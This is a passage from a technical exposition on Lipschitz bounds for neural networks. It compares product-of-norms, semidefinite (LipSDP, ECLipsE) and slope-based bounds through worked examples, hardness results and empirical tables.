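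The bound adds two paths with absolute weight 1 each. But the two hidden units of Network B are never active together, so at any input only one path carries a change. The network 2 max(0, x) from the start of this section has the same absolute weights as Network B and has constant 2, so any bound computed only from absolute weights must be at least 2 for both networks.

Network B's constant also depends on its activation, although the bound is 2 with ReLU, absolute value or tanh. Replacing the ReLUs with absolute values raises the constant to 2, while replacing them with tanh lowers it to 0, because tanh(x) + tanh(−x) = 0.

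The looseness of the bound compounds with depth. Ten copies of Network B in a row still compute |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, but no choice of weights brings their bound below 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

A norm that isn't absolute can give the exact constant for Network B. Let the length of a hidden change z be the largest of |z₁|, |z₂| and |z₁ + z₂|. Erasing a coordinate never lengthens a vector in this norm, so ReLU has constant 1. The first layer's output (1, −1) has length 1. The second layer computes z₁ + z₂, which is at most the length of z in absolute value, so its norm is also 1, and the product is 1. For 2 max(0, x), the same norm gives 2, which is also exact. Unlike a norm with one weight per unit, this norm depends on whether the two hidden units change in the same direction or in opposite directions. Finding a suitable norm for a large network takes a much larger search than choosing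 one weight per unit.

### Layers defined by a fixed point

The hidden state of an implicit network solves x = φ(Ax + Bu), and its output is y = Cx + Du. We can treat the network as an infinite chain of layers that starts from x = 0 and repeatedly replaces x with φ(Ax + Bu). All the layers have the same weights, and each takes the input u directly.

If φ has constant 1 and the input changes by Δu, the change in the state after one more step is at most ‖A‖ times the previous change plus ‖B‖‖Δu‖. After many steps, the change is at most

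(1 + ‖A‖ + ‖A‖² + …) ‖B‖‖Δu‖.

When ‖A‖ is below 1, the steps converge to the unique solution and the sum is 1/(1 − ‖A‖). Adding the output layer gives the Lipschitz bound in *Implicit Deep Learning*:

‖B‖‖C‖/(1 − ‖A‖) + ‖D‖.

For example, let A = [[0.3, 0], [0.4, 0.5]], let B and C be the identity and let D = 0. The absolute row sums of A are 0.3 and 0.9, so in the ordinary ℓ∞ norm the bound is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

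Weighting the norm of the hidden state lowers the bound. With η = (1, 1.6), the norm of x is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|/1.6. The second row of A now contributes 0.4/1.6 + 0.5 = 0.75, so ‖A‖ falls from 0.9 to 0.75. ‖B‖ is still 1, but ‖C‖ rises to 1.6, because C's input is measured in the weighted norm and its output in the ordinary one. The bound is therefore 1.6/0.25 = 6.4. A larger η₂ would reduce ‖A‖ more, but ‖C‖ would grow faster than the denominator. With η = (1, 16), the bound is 33.7.

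The absolute-value bound also extends to endless chains. A path from input to output can now pass through A any number of times, so we add up the contributions of all the powers of |A|. If the spectral radius of |A| is below 1, this sum is finite:

I + |A| + |A|² + … = (I − |A|)⁻¹.

*Implicit Deep Learning* calls |C|(I − |A|)⁻¹|B| + |D| the sensitivity matrix, because each entry bounds how strongly one input can affect one output. In the example it is [[1.43, 0], [1.14, 2]], whose largest row sum is 22/7 ≈ 3.14. With ReLU, 22/7 is the exact ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant, since positive inputs keep both hidden units active. The simpler formula gives 6.4 because it uses the row with the largest absolute sum from each matrix separately, even when no single path combines those rows.

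Feedforward networks are a special case, as *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) notes. If we collect all hidden layers in one state x, some power of |A| is zero because each layer feeds only the next. The sum then has finitely many terms, and the sensitivity matrix is the product |W_m| ⋯ |W₁|.

The simpler formula doesn't always apply directly to a feedforward network, because ‖A‖ may exceed 1. *State-driven Implicit Modeling for Sparsity and Robustness in Neural Networks* (2022) therefore rescales such a network into an equivalent one with ‖A‖∞ below 1. The formula then applies but gives a looser bound than the product rule. For three layers with ℓ∞ norms w₁, w₂ and w₃, setting η = t for the second hidden layer relative to the first gives the bound w₁w₃t/(1 − w₂/t). Its minimum, at t = 2w₂, is 4w₁w₂w₃, four times the ordinary product.

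The sensitivity matrix can also be built from whole layers, or blocks, instead of single units. *Implicit Deep Learning* replaces each entry of |A| with the operator norm of the connection between two blocks, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the receiving block's activation. This version covers activations that are not componentwise. Like AutoLip, it adds up products along paths between blocks, but it also allows loops, which AutoLip does not.

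### One-sided constants

The condition ‖A‖ < 1 treats positive and negative feedback alike. If a hidden unit has a strong negative connection to itself, the connection works against any change and makes the solution more stable, but it still increases ‖A‖. Jafarpour and colleagues replace the norm with a one-sided constant that keeps the signs of the diagonal entries. For weighted ℓ∞ norms it is

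μ(A) = max over i of (aᵢᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} |aᵢⱼ|ηⱼ/ηᵢ).

It is never larger than ‖A‖, and it can be negative. The bound requires activations with slopes between 0 and 1, such as ReLU or tanh.

To see where the sign enters, let the input change by Δu and the solution by Δx, and let i be the coordinate with the largest |Δxᵢ|/ηᵢ. If d is the activation's slope there, then

Δxᵢ = d(aᵢᵢΔxᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} aᵢⱼΔxⱼ + (BΔu)ᵢ).

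Taking absolute values now would turn aᵢᵢ into |aᵢᵢ|. If we first move the term daᵢᵢΔxᵢ to the left-hand side, it keeps its sign. Let s be the weighted length of Δx and β that of BΔu. For μ(A) < 1, taking absolute values and dividing by ηᵢ then gives

s(1 − dμ(A)) ≤ dβ, and therefore s ≤ β/(1 − μ(A)).

The second inequality holds because d/(1 − dμ(A)) increases with d, so the worst case is d = 1. The network therefore has the bound

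‖B‖‖C‖/(1 − μ(A)) + ‖D‖.

Jafarpour and colleagues use 0 instead of μ(A) in their bound when μ(A) is negative, which is valid but looser. For the single unit x = ReLU(−4x + u), their bound is 1, while the argument above gives 1/5, which is exact because x = u/5 for positive u.

In the example with η = (1, 1.6), the diagonal entries of A are positive, so μ(A) = ‖A‖ and the one-sided constant doesn't improve the bound. Changing the entry 0.5 to −0.5 leaves the ordinary ℓ∞ norm at 0.9 and the norm-based bound at 10. But μ(A) falls to 0.3, even without weights, which lowers the one-sided bound to 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. This bound is again exact for ReLU. The sensitivity matrix still gives 3.14 because it uses only absolute values.

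One-sided constants also show that more networks have a unique solution, since μ(A) < 1 is enough. Applying the layer repeatedly may no longer find that solution. For x = ReLU(−4x + 1), iterating from 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Jafarpour and colleagues instead move only part of the way at each step, replacing x with (1 − α)x + αφ(Ax + Bu). With α = 1/5, the distance to the solution x = 1/5 shrinks by at least a fifth per step.

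In tests on handwritten digits, networks with 100 hidden units reached 97.72% accuracy when training limited μ(A) to 0.95, and 97.21% when it limited ‖A‖∞ to 0.95. The larger class of networks allowed by the μ(A) limit therefore gave only a small gain in accuracy. Adding a small penalty on the Lipschitz bound during training reduced the bound by a factor of about 100.

For a large network, we can choose η by linear programming. Davydov and colleagues show that for any limit b, the condition μ(A) ≤ b is a set of linear inequalities in η, so we can find the smallest possible μ(A) by trying different limits and solving a linear program for each. The smallest μ(A) doesn't necessarily give the smallest Lipschitz bound, because extreme weights increase ‖B‖‖C‖. We can include these norms in the linear program by requiring every entry of η to be at least the matching entry of |B|**1**, which keeps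 ‖B‖ at or below 1, and minimising the largest entry of |C|η, which is ‖C‖. Dividing the result by 1 − b gives a Lipschitz bound for each b. In the original example, the limits 0.7 and 0.8 both give 6.67, and the limit 0.75 gives η = (1, 1.6) and a bound of 6.4, the lowest this formula can give.

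## Tighter constants for a whole chain

Ten copies of Network B in a row compute |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1, but every bound that uses only the absolute values of the weights is at least 1,024. A tighter bound must consider several layers together, accounting for the activations between them and the signs of their weights.

### How hard the exact constant is

Scaman and Virmaux proved that it is NP-hard to decide, given W₁, W₂ and a number c, whether the global ℓ2 constant of the ReLU network W₂φ(W₁x) is at most c. Their proof uses networks with an invertible W₁ and W₂ = [1, …, 1], so the output is the sum of the hidden units. If σ is the vector of ReLU slopes at an input, the gradient there is σᵀW₁, and its squared length is the sum of (hⱼ·σ)² over the columns hⱼ of W₁. Because W₁ is invertible, every vector σ of zeros and ones occurs at some input. Finding the constant therefore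 means maximising a convex quadratic function over the corners of a cube, which is NP-hard.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the NP-hardness of computing a two-layer network's Lipschitz constant to every ℓp norm. With d inputs and n hidden units, the ReLUs cut the input space into at most about nᵈ pieces, so we can check them all when d is small. The paper also proves that the problem is W[1]-hard in d, which is standard evidence that the exponent has to grow with d.

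Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Jordan and Dimakis showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant of a single-output ReLU network with inputs in ℓ1 or ℓ∞ to within a factor of about d^(1−c), for any c > 0. Here d is the length of the network's description. The hypothesis states that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so the theorem as stated no longer rules out such an algorithm.

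The conclusion still holds, because *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves a stronger result. Assuming only that P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant of a three-layer ReLU network to within any factor, in any ℓp norm. (A separate lower bound on running time in the same paper does need the refuted hypothesis.) The proof relies on the NP-hardness of deciding whether a two-layer network g without biases is ever positive. Adding one more ReLU gives the three-layer network max(0, g(x)), whose constant is zero if g is never positive and greater than zero otherwise. Approximating the constant to within any factor would therefore decide whether g is ever positive.

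Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time computable upper bound is therefore arbitrarily loose on some three-layer networks. This is a worst-case result, so such bounds may still be tight on many networks of practical interest.

### The largest norm over slope matrices

For any two inputs x and y, the biases cancel and each activation layer multiplies the change by a slope matrix. Going through the whole network gives

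f(x) − f(y) = W_m D_{m−1} W_{m−1} ⋯ D₁W₁(x − y).

We don't know which slope matrices occur, but we know the interval that contains their entries. The largest norm over all such matrices is therefore a Lipschitz bound:

ϑ = max ‖W_m D_{m−1} W_{m−1} ⋯ D₁W₁‖.

Combettes and Pesquet proved this for averaged componentwise activations. It holds for any input and output norms. Wang, Prakriya and Jha call ϑ the "formal global Lipschitz constant" in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (2022).

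To compute ϑ, we only need to try the two ends of each slope interval. If we fix all slopes but one, the matrix product is affine in the remaining slope, so its norm is convex in that slope and is largest at one end of the interval. We can therefore move the slopes to the ends of their intervals one at a time without lowering the norm. For ReLU, we only need to try slopes of 0 and 1.

In Network A, W₂DW₁ = (3d₁, 3d₂), which is longest when both slopes are 1, so ϑ = 3√2. In Network B, W₂DW₁ = d₁ − d₂, so ϑ = 1. Both values are exact. For ten copies of Network B, the matrices multiply to a product of ten such differences, so ϑ is still 1.

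ϑ can exceed the true constant because it treats the slopes as independent. Suppose we change the output weights of Network B to [1, −1]. The network then computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x, which has constant 1. But W₂DW₁ is now d₁ + d₂, so ϑ = 2. The two ReLUs would both have to be on, and no input does that. Ten copies of this network still compute x, while ϑ grows to 1,024.

Biases can make the missing combination possible. If we add 1 to both hidden units of the modified network, both are on when x is between −1 and 1, and the slope there is 2. The formula for ϑ contains no biases, so ϑ also bounds the Lipschitz constant of this network. **For a ReLU network, ϑ is the largest Lipschitz constant that any choice of biases can produce.** Going through the layers in order, we can choose each unit's bias so that the unit is on or off at x = 0, as the slopes that attain the maximum require.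 The Jacobian at x = 0 is then the maximising matrix.

A network with N ReLUs still has 2^N combinations of zeros and ones. Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip method reduces this number. It factors each weight matrix as UᵢΣᵢVᵢᵀ, where Σᵢ contains the singular values and the other two factors do not change Euclidean lengths. It then splits every Σᵢ between two activations into two square roots and cuts the chain there. Each piece contains one slope matrix, so SeqLip can maximise the pieces' norms separately and multiply the results. For three hidden layers of 20 units, this takes about 3 million combinations instead of 2⁶⁰. The SeqLip bound lies between ϑ and the product bound, and equals ϑ when the network has only one hidden layer. For ten copies of Network B, the SeqLip bound is 1.

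To estimate the possible gain, Scaman and Virmaux consider weight matrices that each stretch one direction far more than all others. If these directions are random and the layers are wide, each ReLU layer reduces the bound by a factor of about π. Let u be the direction in which one layer's output is largest, and v the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive. The ReLUs can keep the coordinates where uᵢvᵢ is positive and erase the rest. For random unit vectors in many dimensions, the remaining products add up to about 1/π. With four ReLU layers, the bound would be about π⁴ ≈ 97 times smaller than the product of the matrices' norms.

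SeqLip can't try every combination for hidden layers of more than about 20 units. The greedy version follows the gradient towards a maximum instead, and for very wide layers it keeps only the 200 largest singular values. Both shortcuts can make the result too small. Scaman and Virmaux found errors of at most 1% where they could compute the exact maximum, but the greedy result is an estimate and can't be used in a certificate.

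### The averaged-activation bound

Combettes and Pesquet also give a bound that needs no search over slopes. An averaged activation with weight α is R = (1 − α)Id + αQ, where Id is the identity and Q is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2. For ReLU, α = 1/2. In a network with one hidden layer, let z and z′ be the hidden layer's inputs for x and y, so that z − z′ = W₁(x − y). The output changes by

½W₂W₁(x − y) + ½W₂(Q(z) − Q(z′)).

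The length of the first term is at most ½‖W₂W₁‖‖x − y‖. In the second term, Q cannot lengthen z − z′, so the length is at most ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖‖x − y‖. Adding them gives the Lipschitz bound

θ = ½(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖).

For two layers, this bound is the average of the linear-network bound ‖W₂W₁‖ and the product bound ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. If the product bound has weight α instead of 1/2, the formula becomes (1 − α)‖W₂W₁‖ + α‖W₂‖‖W₁‖, so a smaller α gives a tighter bound.

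In a deeper network, we replace each activation by its two parts in turn. The identity part merges the matrices on either side, and the Q part keeps them separate. With two hidden layers of ReLUs,

θ = ¼(‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖‖W₂‖‖W₁‖).

The number of terms doubles with every layer. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes the method as exponential in depth. But Combettes and Pesquet also prove a recursion that computes θ for the first i layers from its values for fewer layers. The recursion uses only the norms of consecutive products Wⱼ ⋯ Wᵢ, so a network with 50 affine layers needs 1,275 norms instead of 2⁴⁹ terms.

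The bounds always come in the same order:

‖W_m ⋯ W₁‖ ≤ ϑ ≤ θ ≤ ‖W_m‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖.

For one hidden layer of ReLUs, the first inequality holds because all slopes may be 1. To prove the second, write D = ½I + ½(2D − I). The entries of 2D − I lie between −1 and 1, so its norm is at most 1, and the triangle inequality gives ‖W₂DW₁‖ ≤ θ. The last inequality follows from ‖W₂W₁‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. The ℓ2 values for the two test networks are:

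| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear network, ‖W₂W₁‖ | 4.243 | 0 |
| ϑ | 4.243 | 1 |
| θ | 6.865 | 1 |
| Product bound | 9.487 | 2 |
| True constant | 4.243 | 1 |

The linear network's norm is a lower bound for ϑ, but the true constant can be larger or smaller than this norm. For Network B, the norm is 0 and the constant is 1. With output weights [1, −1] instead, the norm is 2 and the constant is still 1.

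θ is loose for Network A because the product ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ still combines weights that no signal passes through together. Weighting the hidden norm repairs this, as it does for the product bound. With the weights (1, 3), the product falls to 4.243, and so does θ. Weighting leaves ϑ unchanged, because diagonal matrices commute and the weights cancel.

For a ReLU network, θ is at least the product bound halved once for each hidden layer, however well the layers cancel, because its last term alone is that large. So θ can still grow exponentially with depth when ϑ does not. Unlike ϑ, though, θ also covers activations that are averaged but not componentwise. For the tanh network with tilted axes, θ is 60.50, between the constant, 59.54, and the product bound, 66.29.

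### Networks without negative weights

**If no weight is negative and the activations are componentwise with slopes between 0 and 1, the linear network's norm ‖W_m ⋯ W₁‖ is a Lipschitz bound.** This holds for any absolute norms on the input and output. Each entry of W_m D_{m−1} ⋯ D₁W₁ is a sum over paths, and each path contributes the product of its weights and slopes. Since these are all non-negative, lowering a slope from 1 cannot increase any entry. The matrix therefore maps any change v to a vector whose coordinates are, in absolute value, at most those of W_m ⋯ W₁|v|. In an absolute norm, |v| and v have the same length, so the bound follows.

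For ReLU the bound is exact, whatever the biases. If all inputs equal the same large positive number, every hidden unit that depends on the input is on, and the Jacobian is W_m ⋯ W₁. Computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard in general, but it is easy for such a network because the constant is the norm of this product.

Combettes and Pesquet prove the result under a weaker condition that allows some negative weights, as long as the paths into each output all have the same sign. In Network B, one path has weight 1 and the other −1, so the condition fails. With output weights [1, −1], both paths have weight 1. The linear norm, 2, is then a valid bound but no longer exact.

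### A semidefinite bound

LipSDP, a method from Fazlyab and colleagues, replaces the search over slopes with a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve in polynomial time.

Consider one hidden layer, and suppose that the input changes by Δx. The hidden units' inputs then change by Δz = W₁Δx and their outputs by Δh. If the slopes lie between 0 and 1, each Δhᵢ lies between 0 and Δzᵢ, so

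Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0.

LipSDP multiplies each of these inequalities by a number tᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for a ρ such that

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δh‖² ≥ 2 Σᵢ tᵢΔhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ)

for all vectors Δx and Δh, including ones that the network can't produce. For changes that it does produce, the right-hand side is never negative. The output change W₂Δh then has length at most √ρ‖Δx‖, so √ρ is a Lipschitz bound.

Both sides are quadratic in Δx and Δh. With T = diag(t₁, …, tₙ), the condition is therefore that the symmetric matrix

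[[ρI, −W₁ᵀT], [−TW₁, 2T − W₂ᵀW₂]]

has no negative eigenvalues. Its entries depend linearly on ρ and T, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program.

For Network B, Δz = (Δx, −Δx). Setting both multipliers to 1 and moving everything to the left-hand side gives

ρΔx² − 2(Δh₁ − Δh₂)Δx + (Δh₁ − Δh₂)².

For ρ = 1 this is (Δx − Δh₁ + Δh₂)², which is never negative. LipSDP therefore proves the bound 1, which is exact. For Network A, the multipliers 2 and 18 with ρ = 18 turn the difference into

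2(3Δx₁ − Δh₁)² + 18(Δx₂ − Δh₂)² + (Δh₁ − 3Δh₂)²,

so LipSDP gives √18, which is exact too.

LipSDP cannot give a bound below ϑ. For any diagonal matrix D with entries between 0 and 1, Δh = DW₁Δx satisfies all the inequalities, so √ρ is at least ‖W₂DW₁‖. LipSDP's bound is therefore at least 2 for the network that computes x and has ϑ = 2.

A variant of LipSDP that takes less computation uses a single multiplier for the whole layer. It uses only the fact that the sum of Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) is non-negative, which is equivalent to ‖2Δh − Δz‖ ≤ ‖Δz‖. The bound θ relies on the same property of averaged activations. By the S-lemma, using a single multiplier does not loosen the bound when there is only one quadratic inequality, so for one hidden layer this variant finds the best bound that the property allows. That bound is at most θ. For Network A it is about 6.44, compared with θ = 6.865.

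For deeper networks, LipSDP adds the inequalities of all hidden layers and checks one matrix with a row for every input and every hidden neuron. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative method with a polynomial-time guarantee, but notes that methods based on it scale much worse than multiplying matrix norms.

### The error in the original LipSDP

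Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. The first uses one multiplier per layer, and the second uses one per neuron. The third, meant to be more accurate, adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons, but it turned out to be wrong.

The idea behind it was that all neurons use the same function φ. If two neurons receive zᵢ and zⱼ at the same input, the slope of φ between these two values also lies in the slope interval. This is true, but LipSDP works with changes between two inputs, and so it needs a different inequality:

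(Δhᵢ − Δhⱼ)((Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ) − (Δhᵢ − Δhⱼ)) ≥ 0.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, gave a counterexample with two ReLUs. Their inputs move from (−1.5, 0) to (0, 1), so Δz = (1.5, 1) and Δh = (0, 1). The left-hand side is −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5. LipSDP uses twice this value, −3. (The paper prints −2, but any negative number refutes the inequality.)

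They also found a network for which the error makes the bound useless. It computes

tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which resembles a cosine between −π/2 and π/2 and has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.93. Both hidden units receive the same change in input, so Δz₁ − Δz₂ = 0. The false inequality then reduces to −(Δh₁ − Δh₂)² ≥ 0, which forces the two outputs to change equally. In reality they don't, because the biases place the units on different parts of the tanh curve. The output changes by the difference between Δh₁ and Δh₂, so the program accepts any positive ρ, however small.

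The versions with one multiplier per neuron or per layer are unaffected, because they use only the inequality for individual neurons. Implementations of LipSDP should therefore restrict T to diagonal matrices with non-negative entries. The 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues still presents the method with the original lemma's set of multipliers.

Inequalities that relate pairs of neurons can help when they concern the neurons' actual values. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) computes local bounds with a broader class of non-diagonal multipliers for ReLU. If a ReLU turns z into h, both h and h − z are non-negative. Any quadratic expression that is non-negative for all non-negative vectors therefore gives a valid inequality when applied to h and h − z, even if it mixes neurons. The paper also gives a test that can confirm that a computed bound is exact.

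### A guarantee for two-layer networks

For networks with one hidden layer and one output, Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how far a semidefinite bound can be from ϑ. Let u be the row of output weights, let A = W₁ᵀdiag(u), and let y be the vector of ReLU slopes. The gradient is Ay, so when inputs are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, ϑ is the largest value of ‖Ay‖₁ over vectors y of zeros and ones.

We can write y = (1 + s)/2, where every sᵢ is +1 or −1, and write the ℓ1 norm as a maximum over another vector r of signs. The problem is then to maximise ½rᵀA(s + **1**), in which every term is a number times a product of two signs. The semidefinite relaxation replaces each sign by a high-dimensional unit vector, and each product of signs by the dot product of the two vectors. This cannot lower the maximum, and an inequality that Grothendieck proved in 1956 limits any increase to a constant factor,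 whatever the size of the matrix. The exact value of this factor is unknown, but it is below 1.783, so the computed bound is less than 1.783 times ϑ.

With inputs in ℓ2, the same approach gives a bound within √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 of ϑ. The factor is smaller because ‖Ay‖² involves the matrix AᵀA, which has no negative eigenvalues. For such matrices, Nesterov proved that the relaxation's value is at most π/2 times the true maximum, and taking the square root gives √(π/2). Wang and colleagues also show that the ℓ2 relaxation and LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron are dual problems with the same optimal value, so LipSDP has the same guarantee for these networks.

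With inputs in ℓ1 and one output, we can compute ϑ without a relaxation. Each gradient coordinate is largest in absolute value when we keep either all its positive terms or all its negative ones, so ϑ is the largest absolute value of these sums over all input coordinates. The true constant is still NP-hard to compute in this case, and the only difficulty is finding which combinations of slopes occur.

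The factors 1.783 and 1.253 compare the computed bound with ϑ, so they don't include the gap between ϑ and the true constant. Wang and colleagues extend the ℓ∞ method to deeper networks by adding slope inequalities for each layer, as in LipSDP, but they don't prove a factor for deeper networks. Their method is useful for networks with many inputs, because converting an ℓ2 bound to ℓ∞ would multiply it by √n for n inputs, or 28 for an image with 784 pixels.

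### Solving one layer at a time

The matrix in LipSDP grows with the network, but most of its entries are zero because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) use this structure to split the large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, so the bound stays the same. A solver still has to handle the smaller constraints together.

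*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) instead goes through the layers in order. Its derivation uses a block version of Cholesky decomposition, but we can also see it as a way of choosing norms for the hidden layers.

Let h be the change in the first hidden layer's output, and let Λ be a diagonal matrix of positive multipliers. The slope inequalities add up to hᵀΛh ≤ hᵀΛW₁Δx. For any two vectors, a·b ≤ ‖a‖² + ¼‖b‖², because ‖a − b/2‖² is never negative. With a = Δx and b = W₁ᵀΛh, this gives

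hᵀM₁h ≤ ‖Δx‖², where M₁ = Λ − ¼ΛW₁W₁ᵀΛ.

If M₁ is positive definite, √(hᵀM₁h) is a norm on the hidden layer, and the first affine map followed by its activation is 1-Lipschitz in that norm. The norm usually mixes coordinates, and an activation can have a Lipschitz constant above 1 in such norms. But the proof treats the affine map and the activation as one step, so it doesn't require the activation to be 1-Lipschitz by itself.

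The same argument carries the norm to the next layer. Starting from M₀ = I, each hidden layer i gets

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ,

and the last affine layer gives the Lipschitz bound √‖W_m M_{m−1}⁻¹ W_mᵀ‖. For fixed multipliers, Xu and Sivaranjani prove that these small conditions together are equivalent to LipSDP's large one.

In Network B, M₁ approaches [[1, 1], [1, 1]] as both multipliers approach 2. In the limit, the squared length of h under M₁ is (h₁ + h₂)², which equals the squared change of the output, so the bound approaches the true constant, 1. No norm with one weight per hidden unit could achieve this. In Network A, the multipliers 2/9 and 2 give M₁ = diag(1/9, 1), which defines the weighted norm that made the product bound exact.

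ECLipsE chooses each Λᵢ before it reaches the later layers. It minimises the bound for the network up to and including the next affine map, Wᵢ₊₁, by solving a semidefinite program about as large as one layer. With one hidden layer, this is the same problem as LipSDP. In a deeper network, the best choice for the next layer may not be the best for the final output, so solving LipSDP for all layers together can give a tighter bound and never gives a looser one. The advantage of ECLipsE is that it solves only small programs, and their number grows linearly with depth.

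A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, avoids semidefinite programming altogether. It uses one multiplier per layer, with the formula

λᵢ = 2/‖WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ‖.

For this choice, every eigenvalue of Mᵢ is at least λᵢ/2, so the final bound never exceeds the product of the spectral norms. The bound is 7.20 for Network A and √2 for Network B. Both are tighter than the product bounds of 9.487 and 2, but looser than θ.

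### Using the input region

A global bound has to allow each ReLU to be on or off. If the inputs stay within a small region, many units can't switch, and we can narrow their slope intervals. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, the 2025 successor to ECLipsE, does this while it goes through the layers. For a ball of inputs with centre c and radius δ, it repeats these steps at each hidden layer:

1. Bound how fast each neuron's input can change with the network's input. For neuron j, this bound is the square root of the j-th diagonal entry of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ.
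2. Run the network at the centre c to find the neuron's input there. Anywhere in the ball, it can differ from this value by at most δ times the bound from step 1.
3. Find the smallest and largest slopes of the activation over that range.
4. Choose the multipliers using these slopes, and compute Mᵢ for the next layer.

In the first layer, the bound in step 1 is the length of the neuron's row of weights, which doesn't depend on any slopes. Each later layer uses only slope intervals that the algorithm has already established, so the procedure isn't circular.

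On the ball of radius 0.5 around (−1, 2), Network A has a local Lipschitz constant of 3, compared with 4.243 globally. The inputs to its two hidden units are −3 and 2 at the centre, and the units' weight rows have lengths 3 and 1. Within the ball, the first input therefore stays between −4.5 and −1.5, and the second between 1.5 and 2.5. The first ReLU is always off and the second always on, so the network is affine on the ball with gradient (0, 3). At radius 1.5, the first unit can switch on, and the local constant rises to the global value.

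When all the slopes in a layer are known, the algorithm merges the affine maps on either side into one, which avoids the error from bounding them separately. As the ball shrinks, more slopes become known or nearly known, and in the paper's tests the bound approached the norm of the Jacobian at the ball's centre.

The new algorithm also has a version without semidefinite programming. This version gets a closed formula by extending any interval of positive slopes down to zero. Unless the whole layer is affine, it therefore cannot use the fact that a ReLU is always on, and it gives a tighter bound only when some units are off or have a smaller maximum slope than before.

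The paper correctly defines the slope interval as the range of the derivative, but two of its explicit formulas are wrong for some inputs. For tanh on inputs from a to b, it gives the largest slope as 1 − tanh²(min(|a|, |b|)). For inputs from −1 to 1, this formula gives 0.42, but tanh has slope 1 at zero. For ELU with parameter γ, the paper gives γ as the smallest slope whenever the inputs include negative values, but the slope at a negative input t is γeᵗ, which is smaller than γ. A slope interval that is too narrow can make the final bound invalid, so an implementation should compute the interval from the derivative itself.

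Numerical errors can also invalidate the bound. A semidefinite solver returns an approximate solution, so its multipliers may not satisfy the matrix inequality that the bound requires. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* therefore checks the inequality after every call to the solver. If the inequality does not hold, the algorithm uses a simpler version for that layer and, if necessary, the closed formula, which needs no solver.

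## How far the product lies above the true constant

The product of spectral norms is quick to compute, and according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* it is arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks. Nobody can compute the true constant of a large network, but we can bound the factor by which the product exceeds it. Dividing the product by a tighter upper bound gives the minimum factor, and dividing it by a lower bound, such as the steepest gradient that a search finds, gives the maximum. If the product is 100, a tighter upper bound is 20 and the steepest known gradient is 5, the product is between 5 and 20 times the true constant. Several of the comparisons below give only one of the two ratios.

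### Small random networks

Combettes and Pesquet drew 1,000 random ReLU networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 units, and 3 outputs. Every weight came from a standard normal distribution. They used the ℓ2 norm, and Pintore and Després later repeated the experiment with the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives each quantity as a fraction of the product bound in the same norm.

| Quantity | ℓ2, mean | ℓ2, minimum | ℓ∞, mean | ℓ∞, minimum |
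|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-value matrix bound | – | – | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| θ (averaged activations) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| SeqLip | – | – | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| K₄ | – | – | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| ϑ (largest norm over slope matrices) | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Linear network | 0.37 | 0.12 | – | – |

The true constant cannot exceed ϑ, so the product is typically at least twice the true constant in ℓ2 and at least about seven times the true constant in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ product is looser because it sums absolute values at every layer, which removes the partial cancellation between terms with random signs. The norm of the linear network is a lower bound for ϑ but not for the true constant, so this experiment gives no upper bound on the overestimate.

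K₄ is a bound that Pintore and Després introduced for ℓ1 and ℓ∞. It expands the ReLUs in the same way as θ, but multiplies matrices of absolute values where θ multiplies norms. With one hidden layer,

K₄ = ½(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖ |W₂||W₁| ‖).

For Network A in ℓ∞ this is ½(6 + 6) = 6, and for Network B it is ½(0 + 2) = 1. Both values are exact, as are the corresponding values in ℓ1.

### Networks with a known constant

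Pintore and Després also tested a network whose constant we can calculate at any depth. It approximates x² between 0 and 1 with the tent function g, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Subtracting g(x)/4, g(g(x))/16 and so on from x gives x² in the limit, and each hidden layer adds one more term. With ℓ hidden layers the network's constant is 2 − 2^(−ℓ). The ℓ∞ bounds are:

| Hidden layers | True constant | Product | θ | SeqLip | Absolute-value bound | K₄ |
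|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 33 | 6.92 | 6.46 | 4 | 1.875 |
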